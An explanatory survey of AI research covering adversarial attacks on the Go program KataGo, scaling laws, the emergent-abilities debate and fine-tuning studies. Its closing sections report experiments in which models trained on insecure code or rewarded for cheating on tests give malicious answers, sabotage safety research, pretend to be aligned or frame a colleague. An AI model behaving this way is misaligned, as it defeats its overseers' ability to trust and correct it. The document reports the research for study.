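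Reaching the fourth strategy took 34 hours, but that figure again understates the amount of practice, which was 31.7 billion steps of simulated time. Training runs that processed too little experience in each update never reached that strategy, and fewer strategies appeared when the researchers varied the surroundings less.

The agents' scores were a poor guide to when they had learned a new strategy. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams didn't have time to lock them all. Box riding caused only a slight rise in how far boxes moved. Baker and colleagues could recognise it by watching the agents play, but they warned that this would become impractical as simulations grew more complex.

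They therefore also gave the agents separate tests of skills such as navigation and building. Experience of hide-and-seek helped slightly on several of these tests, which suggests that much of what the agents had learned was specific to winning the game.

### Beating a superhuman program

A program that beats every human player could still have large gaps, because ordinary games may never reach the positions that would expose them. One way to find such gaps is to train an opponent solely to beat the program, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo, a superhuman Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022).

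Their most effective attack gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo does not respond to the danger in time, although a human player can handle these positions easily. The attacking program wins by exploiting this blind spot, not by being good at Go in general.

The attack could beat KataGo even when the program looked further ahead, using ten million search visits per move, compared with the 1,600 that AlphaGo Zero used in training. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method and used it to win convincingly against several superhuman programs without a computer's help. Since the same method worked on all of them, the weakness was not limited to one network.

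KataGo's developers tried to repair the program by adding positions from the attacks to its training data. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against the repaired versions (*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, 2024).

| Version of KataGo | Visits per move | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, after further repairs | 65,536 | 56% |

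These win rates are lower than the original attack achieved against an unrepaired KataGo, so the extra training helped. But KataGo, though far stronger than any person, still lost more than half its games to an opponent that exploited one kind of mistake. The new attackers used rings of slightly different shapes, which suggests that KataGo had learned to recognise the examples it was shown without learning the general rule about rings.

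Self-play probably leaves gaps like this because the same program plays both sides. If it cannot attack a ring, it gets no practice in defending one. AlphaGo Zero's designers added randomness to its choice of moves so that it would meet more varied positions, but random variation is unlikely to produce a long, deliberate trap. Training on championship games left the Othello network with a similar gap.

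KataGo's weakness is only limited reassurance for anyone worried about a dangerous machine. People can beat a superhuman system, but these researchers first had to find the weakness, and they could play as many games as they liked while looking for it. The same kind of gap is dangerous in a system that people rely on, because excellent results can hide it, as they did with the taxi network.

### What games have that the world lacks

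In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) hoped that similar methods would help with problems such as protein folding and the search for new materials. Success there depends on how far those problems share three advantages of games: fixed rules that can be programmed exactly, an exact score, and practice that requires only computing time.

| | Fixed, known rules | Perfect score | Cheap practice |
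|---|---|---|---|
| Go and chess | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proofs in a formal language | Yes | Yes, for whether a proof is valid | Yes |
| Code with automatic tests | Mostly | Only as good as the tests | Usually |
| Most other work | No | Rarely | Rarely |

Mathematics comes closest to games because a program can check whether every step of a proof follows, provided the theorem and proof are written in a formal language. The program can't judge whether the theorem is worth proving, or whether the formal version matches what the mathematician meant. Formal mathematics also lacks the evenly matched opponent that self-play provides. Even a program that plays Go at random wins about half its games against itself, so it has successes to learn from. A program that tried random steps towards a hard theorem would almost never finish a proof, so it would learn very little. A model that has already learned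 from human mathematics can start from a much better position, and the AI proofs of 2026 show that the difficulty is not a fundamental barrier.

Code is less like a game. A computer can run a program thousands of times and count the tests it passes, but the tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. A system rewarded for passing them may learn to pass them without doing what the user wanted, much as the seekers found a way over the walls that their designers hadn't intended. Software also has to work with users and other programs, both of which change.

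KataGo had all three advantages and still had a blind spot, so there is no reason to expect systems trained on mathematics or code to be free of blind spots. The consequences differ, though. If a gap in a model's mathematics leads to a faulty proof, a proof checker will reject it and the theorem will remain unproved, whereas nothing checks KataGo's moves until it has lost the game. Tests for code offer less protection than a proof checker but more than KataGo has.

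In most other work, practice would be too slow for a machine to learn as AlphaZero did. If each of its 44 million chess games had been a one-day laboratory experiment, 1,000 laboratories working in parallel would have needed about 120 years. A simulator can shorten this, but then the system learns the simulator's rules, including the mistaken ones. For example, a simulator may let players ride a box by pushing themselves along while standing on it, which is impossible in a real playground.

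Comparison with games can also make learning in the wider world look slower than it is. AlphaZero began with random moves, while a language model begins with much of what people have written down. In the Go experiments, a network that Silver and colleagues trained on human games was better than AlphaGo Zero at first, and AlphaGo Zero needed most of a day's self-play to overtake it. Where practice takes a lot of time or money, that head start could matter far more than it did in Go.

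## Comparisons across model sizes: sudden abilities or sudden scores

A single training run for a large language model can cost millions of dollars, so developers try to predict how capable the model will be by training a series of smaller ones and extrapolating. This works very well for the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, but much less well for particular abilities such as arithmetic. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether abilities appear suddenly in larger models or only the test scores rise suddenly.

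### Predicting the loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. When the models had plenty of data, their loss L closely followed a simple formula:

L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)⁰·⁰⁷⁶

where N is the number of parameters. The formula gives a loss of 2.38 for a model with 1 billion parameters, 1.99 for 10 billion and 1.67 for 100 billion. Each doubling of the size multiplies the loss by 0.95. A relationship in which one quantity changes as a fixed power of another is a power law, and researchers call a fitted formula for the loss a scaling law.

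This formula can't hold for ever, because it would eventually bring the loss close to zero, and nobody can predict text perfectly. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with a floor, a term for limited size and a term for limited data. With the constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) later corrected in *Chinchilla Scaling*, it is

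L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N⁰·³⁴⁷⁸ + 2085.43 / D⁰·³⁶⁵⁸

where D is the number of tokens in the training data.

DeepMind's language model Gopher had 280 billion parameters. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so the same computation would also pay for a model a quarter of the size trained on four times as much text. The formula predicts which is better:

| | Large model, less text | Small model, more text |
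|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 350 billion | 1,400 billion |
| Floor | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Added by limited size | 0.050 | 0.082 |
| Added by limited data | 0.125 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.992 | 1.974 |

Hoffmann and colleagues built Chinchilla, which is smaller than Gopher but beat it on a wide range of tests. The predicted difference in loss between the two models is only about 0.02, yet on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

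Researchers have had to correct these laws. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a developer with ten times the computation should make the model about five times as large. Hoffmann and colleagues found that it should be about three times as large, with the training data growing by the same factor. Besiroglu and colleagues then found that one of Hoffmann and colleagues' three estimates was wrong. They recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The original margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann and colleagues had probably done fewer than 500. One of the original researchers confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected fit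 agrees with the other two estimates, so the mistake is more a reason to distrust published constants than scaling laws.

### Smooth loss, uneven abilities

A model with 175 billion parameters should have a loss about 18% lower than one with 13 billion, according to Kaplan and colleagues' formula. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has versions of both sizes. The smaller one added three-digit numbers correctly 8% of the time and the larger one 80% of the time. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters were correct less than 1% of the time.

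Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, used this example to show how a model's loss can be predictable even when its abilities are not. Addition, like any skill that text seldom requires, barely affects the average loss. They compared this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a single day.

Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic thought the combination of predictable loss and unpredictable abilities was bad for safety. Predictable loss makes investing in a larger model less risky, so companies build one. But they can't foresee exactly what it will be able to do, and harmful abilities might be absent from the smaller models on which researchers would have studied them.

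Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of such cases and gave them a name. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. On their charts, scores stay near chance over a wide range of sizes and then rise well above it. Some of the thresholds they listed were:

| Ability | Model | Parameters | Operations in training |
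|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| The same with 4 or 5 digits | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Solving maths word problems better by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Answering MMLU exam questions | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

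The last case had already misled people. GPT-3 did no better than chance at comparing word meanings, and its developers suspected that its design or training method was at fault and proposed trying a different kind of network. Google's much larger PaLM then passed the test without such a change of design.

The thresholds are approximate. Each is the size of the smallest model in a series that did clearly better than chance, and developers had trained only a few sizes. For word meanings, the PaLM models on either side of the threshold had 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, so it could lie anywhere between them. Thresholds also differ between series of models. Wei and colleagues found 14 tasks on which the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance although the larger GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, perhaps because of better training data. One method of teaching models to follow instructions seemed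 at first to need 68 billion parameters, but other researchers soon got similar results with 11 billion.

Wei and colleagues made three claims that people often confuse in later arguments. They wrote that abilities jump between one model size and the next, that people cannot predict these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models, and that people probably do not know the full range of tasks that existing models can perform. The third claim could be true even if abilities grew slowly and predictably, because people could still have overlooked some of them.

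### The case against the jumps

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the scoring method creates most of the apparent jumps. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit answer right with probability p, and mistakes in different digits are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Loss per digit | Average number of digits right | Chance that the whole answer is right |
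|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 9.5 | 0.60 |

The second model in the table gets three more digits right than the first, and its score for whole answers is about 11 percentage points higher. The third model gets only one and a half more digits right than the second, but its score is 49 points higher. Anyone who looked only at whole answers would think the ability had appeared between the second and third models.

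Short tests exaggerate the effect. On a test of 100 questions, the model in the first row has a 91% chance of getting every answer wrong, so it would probably look unable to do the task. Multiple-choice scoring can also hide progress. If the probability a model gives to the correct one of two answers rises from 0.40 to 0.49 and then to 0.51, its answers are marked wrong, wrong and right. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between that probability and 1, falls smoothly from 0.36 to 0.26 and 0.24.

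Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the jumps in multiplication and four-digit addition became steady improvement. When they kept counting wrong answers but used many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They then turned to BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, and rescored the multiple-choice tasks on which Google's LaMDA had seemed to jump. With the Brier score, those jumps disappeared. They also deliberately created apparent jumps in a series of small image networks, which improved smoothly at reproducing pictures but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when only errors below a chosen cutoff counted as success.

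The researchers could not retest most of the other claimed abilities, because companies had not released the models or their answers. Instead they counted the scoring methods behind the claims and found that more than 92% relied on one of two harsh methods, which give credit only for an exactly matching answer or for ranking the right option first. This count does not show how many of the abilities would vanish under a smoother score. It would also be less striking if most of the tests used those two methods anyway, though BIG-Bench often scored the same task in several ways. A stronger point is that BIG-Bench offers tens of thousands of combinations of task, scoring method and model family, so someone looking for jumps would find a few by chance.

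Schaeffer went further than the paper in an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), which reported his view that people could perhaps stop worrying about unpredictable abilities. The paper concludes only that some of the reported emergent abilities seem to be mirages, and warns against taking this to mean that language models cannot have such abilities.

### What a smoother score leaves standing

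Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring problem a year earlier. They found that on six tasks the loss improved in small models while the scores stayed flat, as Schaeffer and colleagues would have expected. But they thought harsh scoring was at best part of the explanation, because many of their cases were classification tasks, which have no long answer in which small errors could multiply.

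Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They compared models by their loss on ordinary text instead of by their size, and tested them on MMLU and C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. They scored the answers by accuracy, by the probability given to the right answer and by the Brier score. All three measures, including the two smooth ones, began to improve only when the loss fell below a certain level.

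This supports the claim that some abilities start late. It supports less strongly the claim that they are unpredictable, since developers can forecast a model's loss and so work out when it will cross a known threshold. They still have to find the threshold, which is hard to do from a series of models that all score at chance.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the choice of score explains some, but not all, of the reported cases. It cites later studies that found sharp changes in smooth measures, in the loss on single examples, and inside networks during training. The experiments with many random seeds are another reason for caution, because a jump between sizes may be partly luck when only one model of each size is compared.

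Other researchers dispute what the tests were measuring. Many of the tests put a few solved examples in the model's input before the question. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Lu and colleagues attribute the supposed emergent abilities to a combination of learning from such examples, memory and knowledge of language. If so, a jump in many different scores may reflect one general improvement in using examples. There would then be fewer new abilities, but a person using the model could still use it for all the new tasks.

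For someone worried about harm, the harsh score is often the right one. A bank account number with nine correct digits out of ten is useless to a thief, and a computer program with one fatal error may not run. If a harmful task has ten steps and each must succeed, increasing the success rate per step from 80% to 95% raises the chance of completing the task from 11% to 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the best score arguably depends on what people care about.

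The smooth score is still useful as a warning, because a developer who knew that a model completed each step 80% of the time could see that a modest improvement would be enough. But neither score is a reliable measure of danger by itself, because the danger also depends on how many attempts someone can make. With about an 11% chance each time, ten independent attempts give a 68% chance of at least one success. If failed attempts take little time or money and are easy to recognise, the ability becomes dangerous well before the score for a single attempt is high.

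### How small jumps could add up to a smooth curve

Single abilities can make real jumps while the loss falls smoothly. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a network's knowledge consists of separate facts and skills, called quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks. In this model, networks learn the most useful quanta first, and the usefulness of the rest falls off as a power law.

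Suppose that the k-th most useful skill helps with a share p(k) of all predictions, where p(k) is proportional to 1/k^(1+α) and α is a positive number. The exponent of the scaling law then follows in four steps:

1. Where a network has the skill it needs, its loss is a. Where it lacks the skill, its loss is a higher number, b.
2. A network with the first n skills therefore has an average loss of L = a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …].
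3. The sum in brackets is roughly the area under the curve 1/k^(1+α) beyond n, which is proportional to 1/n^α.
4. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the network's size N. So L − a is proportional to 1/N^α, which is a power law with exponent α.

With α = 1, for example, the skills a network has not yet learned would account for 5.8% of predictions after it has learned ten skills, 3.0% after twenty and 1.5% after forty. Learning the eleventh skill would completely change performance on the tasks that need it, but it would affect only 0.5% of predictions, too few to notice on a chart of the total loss.

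Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of ones among three digits in a string was odd or even, with a different set of three positions for each subtask. The subtasks' frequencies followed a power law, so some were much more common than others. Larger networks learned more of the subtasks, roughly from most to least common. They tended to learn each one abruptly, but the total loss still fell smoothly.

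The evidence from real language is less clear. The loss of six models from the public Pythia family followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, but the largest model did not fit, and Michaud and colleagues left it out of the calculation. A few words suddenly became predictable at a particular model size. Most became easier to predict at several sizes, and the researchers suggested that predicting these words takes several skills. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because enough small jumps can reproduce almost any rising curve.

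The theory makes one prediction that researchers can check against published numbers, and the numbers don't match it. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to learn each skill, rarer skills require more data in total, and the loss should fall with the amount of data D as 1/D^(α/(1+α)), where α is the exponent for size. The exponent for data should therefore always be smaller than the exponent for size. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, the exponent for size is 0.348, so the exponent for data should be about 0.26, but it is 0.366. Kaplan and colleagues' exponent for data, 0.095, is also larger than the theory predicts from their exponent for size, 0.076.

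*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports a similar problem with training time, where the theory usually gives an exponent that is too small. It offers an alternative in which a network learns skills at regular intervals, like falling dominoes, instead of taking much longer to learn the rare ones. This makes the exponents for size and training time equal, which seems closer to the published results. Separate skills may not be necessary to explain scaling, so a smooth loss does not prove that there are jumps beneath it. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) calculates the exponent for data from two properties of the text: how quickly the next word becomes more predictable with more preceding text, and how quickly the connection between two words weakens with distance.

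### A stricter meaning of emergence

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell think that researchers have used the word "emergence" too loosely. Wei and colleagues took their general idea from the physicist Philip Anderson's essay "More Is Different", but they treated an unexpected jump as enough to count as emergence. In the science of complex systems, emergence means that a system of many parts has gained new large-scale properties that people can describe with far fewer variables than the parts themselves would need. For example, an engineer can predict much of what a gas will do from its temperature, pressure and volume, without following a single molecule.

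By this standard, a sudden rise in an arithmetic score is not evidence of emergence unless someone finds a simpler organisation inside the model that explains it. A gradual rise doesn't count against emergence either. The small network that learned to add by rotating around a circle is probably a better example of emergence than most of the abilities on Wei and colleagues' list, because five rotations replaced a table of memorised sums. This stricter meaning is useful for studying what a model has understood, but less useful for warning of dangerous abilities, since a model could gain those with or without a simpler organisation.

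### How well forecasts work now

Harsh scoring is not the whole problem, because smoother scores have not made abilities easy to forecast. Schaeffer's second study, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (with Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), helped to explain why. It examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests.

To forecast a model's score on multiple-choice questions, researchers would have to predict the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 and the most probable wrong answer 0.01, with the rest going to words that are not among the options. A larger model gives them 0.04 and 0.05, so it gets the question wrong even though it has doubled the probability of the right answer.

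On one set of school science questions, the researchers measured how closely the results for each question correlated with the amount of computation used in training. The correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when they looked only at the raw probability of the right answer, but for only 40% when they compared the right answer with the other options. Using the Brier score did not strengthen the correlation, even though it had removed LaMDA's jumps in the earlier study, so a score can change smoothly and still be hard to predict.

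Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often task scores could be forecast from the loss. They checked whether scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, fitted closely. Some of the other 28 showed a sudden improvement of the kind Wei and colleagues described. On others, larger models did worse, or first better and then worse, and still others had noisy results or no trend.

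Small experimental choices also changed the pattern. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another. The two studies trained models on some of the same data but used different numbers of answer options. The 39% comes from one set of experiments, so it is not a general rate for abilities, and Lourie and colleagues think better methods might raise it. The experiments still show that developers need to check each task before relying on a trend.

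#### Forecasting the best result

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, had more success by asking an easier question. They didn't try to predict how one model would score. They estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed, given the amount of computation in their pre-training. They used about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026 and fitted an S-shaped curve:

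best score = y₀ + H / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

where z is the logarithm of the computation and the other letters are fitted constants. For 10²⁴ operations, the curves gave 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on the hardest problems in a collection of competition mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues fitted each curve to the models of one period and checked it against those of the next. On four of six tests, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Because the share can't exceed 100%, a curve drawn much too high would also come within two points, although a second measure of error guarded against this. A forecast that ignored computation had an average error of 3.6 points across the six tests, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve. The researchers also limited the check to amounts of computation that they had already seen. Their results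 therefore show that the curves stay useful for a few months, but not that they can predict what a much larger model will do.

The curve failed mainly in mathematics, where new models kept exceeding it. In a separate analysis by size and date, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the best models with 13 billion parameters would have scored 3% on the hardest competition problems at the start of the period and 94% at the end. A GPT-3 model of the same size had added three-digit numbers correctly 8% of the time. Because these models were all the same size, extrapolating from size alone would have missed the improvement. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam questions, the estimate for models of that size rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept their advantage.

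#### Following an expert's solution

Researchers can also look for signs of an ability before a model can produce correct answers. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models experts' worked solutions and measured how well the models predicted each next token. A model that cannot solve a problem may still give a high probability to the crucial step when given the earlier steps. The researchers combined measures such as how often the expert's next token was among the model's top five guesses, and gave some tokens more weight than others.

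They predicted how 18 models would rank on difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming that they had not used to choose the measures. The predicted rankings had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on the loss on ordinary text. In another experiment, they used the early part of one model's training to forecast its final scores on ten easier tests, after about 18 times as much training.

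| What the forecast used | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Predictions of the expert's solution | 2.4 |
| Loss on ordinary text | 5.9 |
| Amount of training | 5.5 |

This is an improvement, but the forecasts covered only a single model with 7 billion parameters during its training. Patel and colleagues did not show that the same trends hold from a small model to a large one, which a developer planning a larger model would need to know. They also did not test tasks in which a model acts as an agent, and no single measure worked best everywhere. The method also needs someone to choose a task and supply good solutions to it.

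### Abilities nobody thought to test

Every forecast described here starts with someone choosing a test. Scoring each digit instead of the whole answer can reveal gradual progress in arithmetic, but only if someone is already testing arithmetic. The dispute over jumps therefore has little bearing on whether models have abilities that nobody has thought to test for.

Ganguli and colleagues illustrated this by having language models predict whether a defendant would commit another crime, a task the researchers thought no language model should perform. They used records from more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and gave the models short descriptions that earlier researchers had given to human volunteers. Larger models made more accurate predictions. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, software built for the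 purpose.

The largest model also had a racial bias like that of COMPAS. When the description mentioned race, it wrongly predicted a new crime 2.21 times as often for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The model's developers had not set out to build a tool for criminal courts. The bias grew smoothly among the larger models, with no sudden jump, but it would have gone unnoticed if nobody had asked the model about defendants.

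Users can find such abilities before developers do. The fantasy game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for role-playing, but players worked out how to make it discuss any subject they liked, because the fine-tuning had not removed the model's other abilities.

General forecasts may still give some warning of unlisted abilities if most abilities improve together. Zhang and colleagues found that three underlying factors accounted for about 95% of the variation in scores on their six tests, and that only one clearly rose with computation. A developer who expects that factor to rise a lot has reason to expect improvement on other tasks too, including untested ones. But all six were written tests of knowledge, reasoning or following instructions, so they are weak evidence about what a model might do with software tools or over several days of work.

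## Fine-tuning experiments: what a model learns beyond the lesson

A language model learns from so much text that researchers can seldom trace a particular behavior to its source. Fine-tuning makes this easier to study, because researchers can teach two copies of a model narrow lessons that differ only slightly. If the copies then differ in ways that neither lesson covered, and do so consistently across several random seeds, the difference between the lessons is almost certainly the cause.

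### A city identified from its distances

If developers removed every statement of a dangerous fact from the training data to keep a model from learning it, hints would remain scattered across other documents. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein and colleagues, used harmless facts to test whether a model could piece such hints together.

They gave Paris the name "City 50337" and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on its distances from known cities, one distance per example. One example put it 16,900 km from Sydney. Every known city was at least 2,000 km away, and the researchers added random errors to the distances. A single distance could not identify the city, as the true figures for Paris and London show:

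| Distance from | Paris | London |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 16,960 km | 16,990 km |
| Nairobi | 6,480 km | 6,820 km |
| Chicago | 6,650 km | 6,350 km |

Paris and London are almost equally far from Sydney. The distance from Nairobi rules out London but leaves two possible points, Paris and a spot in the Atlantic off West Africa. The distance from Chicago rules out the Atlantic spot. Because of the added errors, anyone solving the puzzle would also have to average over many examples.

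After training on about 5,000 distances from each of five hidden cities to other places, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time without writing down any reasoning. It could also combine the answer with what it already knew. When asked which food was common in the hidden city, it assigned a 57% probability to the right option, even when the wrong options came from neighbouring countries. It failed when the researchers put up to 200 examples in its input instead of training it on them, so it had probably worked out the cities during training rather than while answering.

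In another task, GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned only on pairs of numbers and could then write the formula that connected them, if it was as simple as x + 14. It struggled with more complicated formulas, and did poorly when the examples mixed two formulas without naming either. GPT-4 did better on all four tasks that both models attempted. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to infer anything dangerous this way, because that would require much more complex reasoning. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the 56% is a poor guide to what a model could infer now.

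### Insecure code and malicious answers

A model can also learn more about how to behave than its examples show. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe an effect they first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help. Each answer contained only code with a security flaw, and nothing warned the user about the flaw.

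The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as the researchers had intended. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave harmful answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Misalignment means behavior that conflicts with what people want from the model.

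In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not show the effect. Neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests, and the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests, so the effect was not just a loss of caution. Another control used the same insecure code, but the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. These models did not become broadly malicious either, so the flawed code alone could not explain the effect. The two sets of examples differed in whether the writer of the answers appeared to be helping the user or sabotaging them. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent matters more than the content.

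*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, by Soligo and colleagues (2026), reports that experts in a survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. The effect depends heavily on the model. Betley and colleagues found almost none of it in weaker models, but GPT-4.1, a later model than GPT-4o, gave harmful answers about half the time.

They also tested whether developers could stop training early and keep only the intended lesson. They checked copies of an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, every ten training steps. After about 40 steps, the copies learning insecure code began to favour harmful answers more than the copies learning secure code did. The two groups already wrote different code by then, but the first group was still getting better at writing insecure code, so stopping early enough to avoid the side effect would have left the lesson only partly learned.

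### A character already in the model

The leading explanation is based on a language model's learned ability to imitate many kinds of writer. Training on examples of sabotage could teach the model a narrow rule about putting flaws in code, or it could strengthen a general malicious character the model can already imitate, since such a character would write insecure code too. Soligo and colleagues found that models can learn the narrow rule, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient.

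At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They first showed that bad advice on health, law, car maintenance and other subjects had the same effect as insecure code. One model that had trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a model's internal activity into separate features, and searched in three steps:

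1. They measured how active each of 2.1 million features was before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and chose 1,000 that had become more active.
2. They artificially strengthened each of these in the original GPT-4o and looked for malicious answers.
3. They kept the ten with the greatest effect and weakened them in the fine-tuned models.

One feature, the "toxic persona", had the strongest effect. Strengthening it made the original model malicious, and weakening it suppressed malice in the fine-tuned models. Like the edits to Othello-GPT's board, these interventions are better evidence than a probe could provide.

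Wang and colleagues also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, by rewarding bad answers. A reward contains far less information than a written example, so it would be surprising if it could create a malicious character from nothing. They take the result as a sign that training draws on something already in the model.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that narrow fine-tuning erodes the safety training developers give their models. This can't be the whole explanation, because a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training showed the effect about as strongly. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had only been pre-trained.

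A more serious challenge comes from Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. If fine-tuning gave a model a wholly evil character, its answers should be evil on every subject. For each of 822 questions, they measured how much the original model's internal activity resembled its activity for the training examples. The less alike they were, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers (an average rank correlation of −0.73). Models simply told to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. Changing the format of the training examples, by rewriting bad advice as code or insecure code as advice, also cut the rate of harmful answers by about half on average.

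Li and colleagues also tested whether different lessons strengthen the same direction of activity inside a model. In a model that had trained on bad medical advice, they removed the direction most associated with its harmful answers, and the rate of such answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. When they instead removed the corresponding direction from a model that had trained on insecure code, the rate rose to 15.3%. Evidently, the lessons did not all produce harmful answers through the same direction. Lessons in the form of advice did produce similar directions, however, and most of Wang and colleagues' lessons took that form. The results are evidence against a complete change of character, but there could still be a change that appears mainly when a question resembles the lesson.

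All these lessons were artificial, since researchers had asked language models to write the wrong or unsafe answers. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on mistakes made by people, the broad effect appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned.

### Learning to cheat

In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when training rewards it for writing code that passes tests without solving the problem. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reports that the cheating models went on to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious users and pretend to be better aligned than they were.

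MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested a countermeasure that researchers call inoculation prompting. They added a sentence to the training instructions saying that cheating was acceptable in this setting. The models still learned to cheat, but the other misconduct mostly did not appear. This fits the result with code for a class, since cheating with permission is weak evidence of bad character.

Two groups have tried to reproduce these results on models that anyone can download. Both made cheating easier to learn by describing the available cheats to the models.

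| | Jose and Stastny | Golechha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | Two Olmo 3 and two GPT-OSS models, 7 to 120 billion parameters |
| Learned to cheat | Yes, in most runs | Yes, in most settings |
| Other misconduct | Clear increase | Increase in some models only |
| Effect of giving permission | Misconduct about as low as in models that never cheated | No measurable benefit |

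*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) measured misconduct with six tests. When the instructions described the cheats, the most misaligned models' misconduct rates averaged between 4% and 6%, but varied widely from test to test. In one test, a model that helps with financial trading can expand its own role by framing a colleague for breaking the law. The larger Olmo model did this in 27% of trials. The smaller one did so in as many as 65% after learning about the cheats from invented documents rather than from its instructions. The largest GPT-OSS model hardly changed when the instructions described the cheats, and its misconduct fell in one combined setting.

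Cheating can clearly lead to worse conduct, but these unexplained differences make it hard to say that it generally does. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with real coding tasks, cheating led to more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but not to the broad malice that followed bad advice.

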